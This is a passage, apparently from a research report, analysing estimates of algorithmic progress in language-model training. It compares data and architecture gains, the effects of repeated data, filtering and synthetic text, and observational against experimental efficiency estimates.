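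### Methods that make large runs possible

Some methods shorten training substantially even though they save almost no operations. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, FlashAttention had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.00 but cut training time from 484 minutes to 320. The model performed the same calculations, but the chip spent less time moving data. A developer with a fixed number of chips and a deadline could therefore use about 1.5 times as much compute.

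Small ablations can also fail to show how a method affects training stability. Suppose a method has a gain of 1.05 in small models, which all train successfully with or without it. In large models, every run succeeds with the method, but only one in four succeeds without it. If a failed run uses as much compute as a successful one, a developer without the method needs four runs on average to get one good model. The method's gain at that scale is therefore 4 × 1.05, or 4.2, compared with the 1.05 measured in small models.

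Gundlach and colleagues saw signs of this in their own work. RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules saved little compute but made training more reliable. They measured a 1.67-fold gain for AdamW over SGD using small batches of 64 sequences per update. With batches above 128, they found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer trained with SGD. Large runs need far bigger batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so the comparison measures AdamW's advantage only at batch sizes where SGD still works.

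In the extreme case, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. A model too large for one chip's memory can't be trained unless software divides it among several chips. An ablation on a model that fits on one chip would show no benefit from that software, but without it a developer with ten times as many chips couldn't train a larger model.

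## Experiments that change the training data

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Ablations of architectures and optimisers can't test this argument because they keep the training text fixed. Millidge thinks that few new methods have had a massive effect in recent years, and that the main exceptions, reinforcement learning and the specialised training just before it, depend heavily on good data.

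Millidge's main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but perform vastly better. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to newer training text, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the text, because Qwen3's datasets were also bigger and its smaller models learned from larger ones. Millidge presents the argument as a judgement from experience and proposes testing it by training an old and a new architecture on old and new text, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

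### Why these experiments use benchmarks

An experimenter who changes only the architecture can compare models by their loss on the same held-out text. If the training text changes too, that comparison favours the model whose training text most resembles the held-out text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, for example, Pachocki warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general capabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Most data experiments therefore use benchmark scores, which are noisier than loss.

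DataComp-LM, a public testbed from 2024, is an early large example. It gave research teams a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), standard training recipes for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and 53 tests. Teams could change the selection of text and little else. Filtering documents with a trained model was the most important step, and a simple text classifier did this better than more elaborate methods. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 1% of the original crawl.

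Benchmarks also bias the results, because which training text works best depends on the test. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team that included Apple researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks, then trained models on the top-ranked documents. Across more than 500 models, this gave a 2.1-fold compute-equivalent gain over DCLM-Baseline and a 4.7-fold gain over the same pool of documents without such a filter. The two figures imply that DCLM-Baseline's gain over that pool was about 2.2-fold.

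Some of the 4.7-fold gain comes from tailoring the training text to the ten benchmarks used for testing. Models trained on this text did best on those benchmarks but lost some broader ability. Models trained on text selected to resemble 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten, so better selection also brings a more general benefit.

### Six years of models and text

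In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment much like the one Millidge proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public text corpus, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and include changes to the optimiser, position encoding, normalisation and activation function. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which documents would improve a model.

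Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests that are mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements to training text gave a 12.0-fold compute-equivalent gain, and six years of improvements to model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, better text accounts for about 66% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

This supports Millidge, but only for one period and one type of model. The comparison starts after the switch to the Transformer, which produced the largest gain in the architecture ablations. It also ends with a dense model, so it leaves out mixtures of experts.

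### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, a statistical model in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points explains 88% of the variance in scores. But they also report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains multiply to about 44-fold.

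Effects that add in benchmark points need not multiply in compute. Suppose the old model scores 30 on the old text. New text adds 6 points, a new recipe adds 4, and both together add exactly 10. The table converts these scores into compute:

| Score | What reaches it at the original compute | Compute the old combination would need |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Old recipe, old text | 1× |
| 34 | New recipe, old text | 4× |
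| 36 | Old recipe, new text | 6× |
| 40 | New recipe, new text | 12× |

The separate gains multiply to 24, but the joint gain is only 12 because scores in this example rise faster at higher compute, so the last few points take only a small proportional increase in compute. The joint gain equals the product only if the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A steepening curve is plausible for small models, since their scores start near what guessing would give.

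But steepening alone probably can't explain the gap between 15 and 44. If the effects added exactly in points, the old combination would gain as many points between 12 and 15 times its original compute as it gained over the first 3.7-fold increase. Its curve would have to be about six times as steep at the end as at the start, which seems unlikely for an average over ten tests.

A better explanation may be that the two kinds of improvement overlap. If scores rise linearly with log compute, and both separate gains are relative to 2019, a joint gain of 15-fold means that better recipes cut the compute needed 3.7-fold on the 2019 text but only 1.25-fold (15/12) on the 2025 text. An additive model still explains 94% of the variance in a two-by-two table of old and new recipes and corpora with these gains, so the 88% that Patel and Han found is compatible with a strong interaction.

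The gap may also be partly an artefact, because a yearly rate fitted through all seven years can differ from a comparison of the first and last. Patel and Han trained only one model for each combination in the grid that produced the 88% figure, so some of the unexplained variance is noise.

Data remains the larger factor even if the overlap is real. It accounts for 92% of a 15-fold joint gain if it is improved first and 52% if it is improved second. Averaging over both orders, as in a Shapley calculation, gives 72%.

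### What the small runs leave out

Patel and Han name several limits to their result. The models are small, the tests are easy, and most of the corpora come from the same web crawl. The experiment also excludes synthetic data and post-training, where developers have made many of their recent gains.

Small runs can help identify the better corpus. Ai2 compared 25 corpora and found that experiments with up to 10,000 times less compute predicted well how the corpora would rank for models with 1 billion parameters, as measured by the knowledge test MMLU and an easy science test. But a correct ranking doesn't show that the better corpus's advantage stays the same size as models grow, and frontier models are far larger than 1 billion parameters.

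Patel and Han expect the gain from better text to shrink in larger models, because poor text displaces something useful in a small model, while a large one has room for both. They also think their 3.7-fold figure understates the value of model research, because much of that research makes larger training runs possible instead of making small ones cheaper. They cite a later essay by Millidge, *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), for this view.

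The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of having more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply without repetition. The 12-fold gain must therefore come almost entirely from the text's content. At 10^24 FLOP, the same ratio requires 1.8 trillion tokens, or about 200 passes through OpenWebText. A larger corpus would then be valuable even if its text were no better on average.

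Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer may need more text of a kind it already has (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or examples of skills that the corpus lacks (coverage). Replacing one corpus with another usually changes quantity, quality and coverage together.

### Repeating a limited corpus

To test whether the quantity of data limits a model, researchers fix the number of unique tokens and add compute by training for more passes (epochs) or enlarging the model. Quantity is a limit at the margin if fresh text would help much more than repeated text, but not if repeated text works as well.

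In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises them, up to about four epochs did almost no harm compared with fresh text, further epochs helped until about 16, and the benefit ended at about 40. Their equation gives the number of fresh tokens that a repeated corpus is worth:

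D′ = U · (1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R\* is 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.

In this equation, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Real models can get worse, because they start to memorise the training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and added a penalty for this overfitting to the scaling law:

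L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

The first three terms treat repeated tokens as new. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the number of extra epochs and parameters per unique token. P measures how prone a training method is to overfitting. Even this simple version fitted the 2023 data better than the original equation.

A version with more constants implies that, above a certain amount of compute, a developer with a fixed corpus should train a larger model for fewer epochs. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, this rule chose 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, while the older equation chose 950 million parameters and seven. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

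Lovelace and colleagues also varied weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The table shows perplexity for models trained on the same 250 million unique tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Standard weight decay | Ten times the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| 10^19 | 23.1 | 20.3 |

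With the standard setting, doubling compute from 5 × 10^18 FLOP made the model slightly worse, so data looks like a strict bottleneck. With stronger weight decay, the same increase in compute helped a good deal. The corpus was identical, so the apparent bottleneck belonged partly to the training method. (The equation chose each model's size and number of epochs, and a different choice might have done better under the standard setting.)

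Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, took this further by asking how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. Under the usual recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After the team tuned weight decay, to as much as 30 times the standard value, the loss kept falling as models grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

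Here N is in billions of parameters. At 1.4 billion parameters, the model's loss is only 0.04 above the limit of 3.43, so making the model larger could barely reduce it. Data is then very nearly a strict bottleneck for that method. But averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.27, even though each had only 300 million parameters. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe needs 5.17 times as much data as their best combination of methods to reach the same loss.

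They also cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows only 3%. If the number of tokens a developer wants grows with the square root of compute, demand doubles each year, and a 5.17-fold reduction in the data needed postpones a shortage by about two and a half years. The reduction also depends on the methods working at frontier scale, where training uses far more than 200 million tokens.

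Experiments that repeat training data provide further evidence that data and model gains are not independent, since the best architecture can depend on how much data a developer has. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit faster than dense ones and lose their advantage as repetition increases. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that models that fill in hidden words outperform the usual next-token predictors when text is scarce.

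The stage of training matters too. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that in a form of post-training where models imitate long worked solutions, several passes through a small set of examples can beat one pass through a larger set at the same compute. The number of unique tokens is therefore a poor guide to whether post-training data is scarce.

### Filtering depends on compute

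A strict filter raises the quality of the training data but reduces its quantity, and compute determines which matters more. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best filter kept the top 3% of the pool at 10^20 FLOP, and the trend pointed to the top 30% at 10^23, even though no model repeated its data. Unlike the Transformer's gain, the gain from a strict filter therefore shrinks as compute grows.

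Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested training without a filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five standard filters to it, and trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on the unfiltered text and each filtered version. The unfiltered text was the worst choice with little compute, but it became the best for models with at least 330 million parameters after enough training.

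The researchers measured loss on three collections of relatively clean text, which should have favoured the filtered versions. Some supposedly bad text helped. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better when they added documents with their words in random order, probably because such documents still show which words occur together.

Quality may still matter. The unfiltered text did better partly because there was so much more of it. The strictest filter left only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, so a long training run had to repeat them many times. Mohri and colleagues also expect text with false statements to do lasting harm, but they found little of it in a small check of the crawl.

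The compute needed for an unfiltered pool to beat a filtered one rises quickly as the pool grows. Mohri and colleagues project that the full 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version, only at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, at least 24,000 times smaller than the full pool. If the projection is roughly right, developers still benefit from filtering today but should filter less strictly as they gain compute.

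A moderate filter may also be best when text is scarce. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, training once on all the unfiltered text beat training repeatedly on a strictly filtered subset, but a moderate filter with some repetition was probably better than either.

### Synthetic text

Developers can also make new text with existing models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. Depending on the mixture, a model with 7 billion parameters had made the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in clearer prose, rewriting them as questions and answers, or writing textbook-style chapters from scratch.

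At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third synthetic rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was notably worse. Synthetic text therefore helped only when mixed with human text. Fits to the results suggest that larger models tolerate a smaller share of synthetic text.

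The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Kang and colleagues compared against unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page as clear prose has some of the same benefits as filtering, so the gain over well-filtered text would probably be smaller.

The speedup also doesn't count the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 14 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model that generated the text. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 6 billion. If a third of the tokens are synthetic, generating them adds at least 78% to the compute for the training run, which cuts a 5- to 10-fold speedup to 2.8- to 5.6-fold. This extra compute matters less if the developer reuses the text for many models or trains a much larger one. Kang and colleagues found that using generators larger than about 8 billion parameters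 did not necessarily produce better training text, so the compute per generated token need not rise with the size of the model being trained.

In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel describes reinforcement learning as another way to turn compute into training data, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. This only works if the model already succeeds occasionally, so Patel thinks developers still need many worked examples from human experts in each new field.

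## How far the observational and experimental estimates agree

Experiments suggest that better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.1 a year, while studies of released models put the factor between about 2.7 and 16. The difference matters a lot for forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, models whether automated AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration while compute and human labour stay fixed. This acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, which accounts for 45% of the total.

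### The estimates side by side

The estimates are easier to compare as yearly gains. A total gain of G over T years equals a yearly gain of G^(1/T), and a halving time of h months equals a yearly gain of 2^(12/h). Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months is therefore a 2.7-fold yearly gain. The table marks a rate as "not comparable" if it is based on a different kind of outcome from theirs.

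| Estimate | Period | Training compute (FLOP) | Outcome | What counts as progress | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, regression | 2012–2023 | Mostly 4 × 10^17 to 10^22 | Loss | Everything except parameters and tokens | 2.7-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression | 2023–2025 | Frontier runs | Combined test scores | Everything except training compute | 6-fold (not comparable) |
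| Mertens and colleagues, regression | 2022–2025 | Up to 10^27.6 | MMLU-Pro | Gains that all developers share | 3.5-fold (not comparable) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | 2023–2025 | Lowest known for each score | Index of ten tests | Everything, including learning from larger models | 16-fold (not comparable) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 2012–2023 | About 10^15 | Loss | Architecture and training method | 1.2-fold |
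| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs plus literature | 2012–2023 | About 10^15 | Loss | The same, plus mixture of experts, data and tokenizers | 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | Loss | Architecture, training method, mixture of experts, and the split between parameters and tokens | 2.1-fold |
| Grid of yearly model recipes and web corpora | 2019–2025 | Up to 10^19 | Ten easy tests | Model recipes and web text | 1.6-fold (not comparable) |

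The rate for Mertens and colleagues is a rough conversion that spreads their 7.5-fold shared gain over about 1.6 years, the time between the midpoints of their first and last periods.

Similar rates can also describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first comes from the regression on language-model loss, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the third comes from the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. A developer could make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so the third estimate doesn't confirm the first.

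### From 22,000-fold to 3,360-fold

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the widest gap between comparable estimates. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a total gain of 22,000-fold. In small training runs, a modern Transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other papers for three innovations they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying all four numbers gives 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

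They then estimated what the innovations would save at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical large training run in 2023.

| Step | Gain | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | Extrapolated about five orders of magnitude in compute for the Transformer and eight for the LSTM |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Calculated from a published scaling law |
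| Later changes to the Transformer | 1.3 | Measured in small models and assumed constant |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | Taken from other papers and assumed constant |
| All steps together | 3,360 | Product, before rounding |

None of these gains was measured at 10^22 FLOP. The second step also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developer used.

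The 22,000-fold figure is about 6.5 times the 3,360-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents. The 3,360-fold figure excludes data and tokenizers as too uncertain, although the 76-fold figure for small runs includes them, at factors of 3 and 1.6. Applying the same factors to the extrapolated total raises it to about 16,000 and reduces the gap to a factor of 1.4.

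The grid of recipes and corpora gave a 12-fold gain from better text over six years. Using 12 instead of 3 as the data factor would raise the experimental total from below the observational estimate to about 65,000, nearly three times that estimate. The 12-fold gain doesn't belong in this calculation, because it comes from test scores rather than loss and covers different years. But the factor of 3, which comes from a survey of other papers, isn't much more reliable.

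The periods also differ slightly. Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000-fold as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. A halving time of 8.4 months gives about 54,000-fold over eleven years, which widens the gap between the observational and experimental estimates from 6.5-fold to 16-fold. The experimental rate also depends on the start date. The 3,360-fold gain averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012. All the innovations in the reconstruction date from 2017 or later, and counting from that year raises the average to 3.9-fold.

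### Why near agreement is weak evidence

Both totals are so uncertain that they could hardly have disagreed. Over the period covered by the 22,000-fold estimate, Ho and colleagues' 95% interval corresponds to a total gain of between about 350-fold and more than 100 million-fold. The reconstruction ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A central estimate of 500-fold or 30,000-fold would also have been compatible with the regression.

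Gundlach and colleagues also knew the number they were trying to explain, so their reconstruction was not a blind prediction. Their total has roughly halved between versions, but the share of the gain they attribute to the two scale-dependent changes has been steadier. *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a forum post about an earlier version, puts that share at 91% for 2025 budgets, and the latest paper puts it at 88% for 2023 budgets.

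The observational figure could itself be wrong. If the true rate were 1.5-fold a year and the selection bias that Whitfill describes had raised the estimate to 2.7-fold, the true gain over ten years would be only 58-fold. The extrapolation would then be far too high, and its closeness to 22,000 would be a coincidence. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, sees no straightforward way to compare the two numbers, because the older estimates assume that a method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Ho considers the experiments a plausible explanation of how progress could look so fast.

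Agreement between experiments and observational studies can still be valuable, because the two usually go wrong for different reasons. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) recommend using several approaches in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, and note that checking a small-scale result still requires training larger models. Developers have done this successfully for loss. DeepSeek, for example, predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used 1,000 times less compute. But DeepSeek kept the same recipe and extrapolated over a much shorter distance than Gundlach and colleagues did.

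Training a larger LSTM would be a useful check on the extrapolation. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM trained with 10^19 FLOP, about 100 times the compute of the largest one in the study, would reach a loss of 4.02. An early-style Transformer could match that with about 40 times less compute. If the LSTM reached 3.90, the Transformer's compute advantage would be only about 20-fold. One well-tuned run could show whether the extrapolation already fails two orders of magnitude beyond the data, but it couldn't confirm the extrapolation over the remaining six.

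### Progress compared with what?

The rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but shows no yearly gain relative to a dense Transformer, because it is always twice as efficient as that model.

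The 63% comes from growth in compute. In the fitted curves, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.33, and the study assumes that compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. Since 4.1^0.33 is 1.59, developers who only trained the same Transformer with more compute would appear to make about 59% progress a year. This differs from 63% because the published exponents are rounded.

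A regression on released models has no explicit reference algorithm, but its estimate of how much compute helps affects the result in the same way. With an unchanged Transformer, the loss above the irreducible minimum shrinks as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.089. If the regression uses a lower exponent, it underestimates compute's contribution and attributes the difference to the passage of time.

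| Exponent in the regression | Apparent yearly progress | True yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067, the LSTM's | 59% | 0% |
| 0.078, halfway between | 22% | 0% |
| 0.089, the Transformer's | 0% | 0% |

The regression can estimate the exponent correctly if every year's models cover a wide range of compute. An old and a new model with equal compute would then perform equally well, and the time trend would vanish. Estimating the exponent is much harder if compute and release date rise together, or if one exponent has to fit both LSTMs and Transformers. Ho and colleagues' sample has both problems, so some of their 2.7-fold yearly gain probably reflects existing methods used at larger scale.

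Forethought used an earlier version of the experimental results to estimate how much more slowly efficiency would improve if compute stopped growing. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, so the compute needed halved about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency rose 155-fold, and the halving time was about 13 months. The yearly gain therefore falls from about 3.3-fold to 1.9-fold, and almost all of the gain at fixed compute comes from the switch to the Transformer.

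### Davidson's case for frequent measurement

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependent methods inflate estimates of progress, but thinks the effect on AI companies' own estimates is small. He focuses on the ratio r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In many models, automated research sets off a software intelligence explosion if r is above 1. Compute would stay roughly constant during such an explosion, so the relevant efficiency gain is the one at constant compute.

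Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of extra compute, it could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If matching that smaller model with 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

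The difference is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. A company that compared its 2026 model with methods from 2020 would also count the value that years of compute growth had added to every method developed since. Davidson guesses that companies compare new methods with recent ones every few months, and concludes that scale dependence is probably not a significant obstacle to an explosion.

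Extending the example shows how much the interval matters. In Davidson's numbers, tripling compute raises the gain from 2.5 to 3.3, so the gain grows as compute to the power of 0.26. Suppose that compute keeps tripling every year and that new methods with the same properties arrive evenly through each year.

| How the company measures progress | Apparent yearly gain | Overstatement of r |
|---|---|---|
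| At constant compute | 2.5-fold | None |
| Against last quarter's methods | 2.7-fold | 8% |
| Against last year's methods | 3.3-fold | 31% |
| Against methods from five years ago | 5.9-fold | 94% |

Davidson is right that frequent measurement removes most of the distortion. With quarterly comparisons, the error is minor, especially compared with the other uncertainties in r. But with yearly comparisons, which Davidson uses in the example, a company that estimated r at 1.2 would have a true r of about 0.9, which is below the threshold. That could matter because Tadepalli's calibration puts efficiency progress close to the minimum needed for an explosion.

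The argument also depends on how companies measure progress, which outsiders don't know. Davidson asks them to publish the data. Until they do, the argument is of little use for estimates from released models, because outsiders have neither a scaling curve for last year's methods nor a small model trained with this year's methods. The regression that produced the 22,000-fold figure uses a single exponent for about a decade, so it is closer to the last row of the table than to the second.

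### Testing a method where the answer is known

Economists can check an observational method more directly by comparing its estimate with an experimental result. In 1986 Robert LaLonde did this with data from the National Supported Work programme, an American experiment that randomly assigned people to job training. Comparing the trainees with the control group gives the true effect of the training, apart from chance. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from national surveys, applied the usual statistical methods and compared the results with the experiment's. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025) recounts that the methods of the time did not reliably reproduce the experimental result.

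Researchers still use the data to test new methods. In a common version with 185 trainees and 260 controls, training raised annual earnings by $1,794. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) used this version to examine a method that estimates an effect from an earlier stand-in for the outcome. The stand-in was earnings in 1975, before the training began, so the method was bound to fail. In one set-up, its estimate was $1,645 too low. A statistical test meant to detect such failures did so in only 15% of trials, so without the experiment an analyst would usually have missed the error.

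The same design could test boundary fits and regressions on AI models. A researcher would train a model with every combination of several recipes, datasets and compute budgets to measure the true effect of each. The researcher would then keep only the runs that developers would plausibly have chosen, hide the details that outsiders can't see, and fit the boundary or regression to what remains. Repeating this with thousands of different samples would take little extra compute, because the models would already be trained.

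A grid of eight runs is enough to show the idea. The entries are invented test scores.

| Recipe | 10^17 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| New | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 |

Ten times more compute adds 10 points, and the new recipe adds 5. In the first year, only the old recipe exists, and two developers train with 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP. In the second year, one developer uses the new recipe and another still uses the old one. One trains with 10^19 FLOP and the other with 10^20. On average, developers' methods have improved by 2.5 points, equivalent to 1.8 times more compute.

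An analyst who sees only the score, compute and year of these four runs gets very different answers depending on who trained the largest model.

| Largest run in the second year | Progress in methods, from the regression | Points per tenfold compute, from the regression | Rise in the upper edge from 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.8-fold | 10 | 10 |
| Developer with the new recipe | 0.6-fold | 12.5 | 15 |
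| Developer with the old recipe | 10-fold | 7.5 | 5 |

If the developer with the better recipe also has the largest budget, the regression indicates that methods got worse, whereas it indicates a tenfold improvement if the other developer has the largest budget. The upper edge is also misleading, because in the second case the benefit of compute seems to halve at the top of the range. Having only four runs exaggerates the problem, but more runs wouldn't remove it if developers kept choosing their budgets the same way.

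Whitfill's simulation uses a similar idea, but it generates its results from an equation. With real training runs, the test would also cover interactions between methods, noisy benchmarks and gains that change with scale. The grid of yearly recipes and corpora could supply part of the data. But the grid includes every combination at only one level of compute, so it can't show whether a method measures the effect of compute correctly.

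The people in LaLonde's surveys had made their own choices, but in this version the AI researcher has to guess how developers choose. The test would therefore show how wrong a method is under each assumed pattern of choices, but not which pattern is real. It would also need several independent grids. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) warns that relying heavily on one benchmark such as LaLonde's can lead a field to tailor its methods to that dataset.

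No published study appears to have run the full test on language models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It trained a statistical model to predict the test scores of 92 open base models from the choices their developers had made. Adding architecture and data features to model size and token count reduced the prediction error by 3–28%, depending on the test. The most influential features mostly concerned data or scale, while other architectural choices had minor effects. Those minor effects broadly agree with the small gains Gundlach and colleagues measured for most changes to the Transformer.

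Liu and colleagues then checked two of their findings by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of text. Their analysis of released models had suggested that about 8% code was best for language tasks alone, that 15–25% code gave the best balance between language and programming, and that more web text made models less truthful. The new runs largely confirmed both findings. The main exception was that one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%.

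This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than LaLonde's. Liu and colleagues trained each new model on only 10 billion tokens. They mostly measured loss because differences in accuracy might have been too small to detect. They checked whether the two kinds of evidence agreed on the direction of an effect and the approximate best mixture, but did not compare effect sizes. Earlier experiments had already found that a moderate share of code helps. Most importantly for estimates of progress, Liu and colleagues did not test whether a regression can separate the effect of compute from that of release date.
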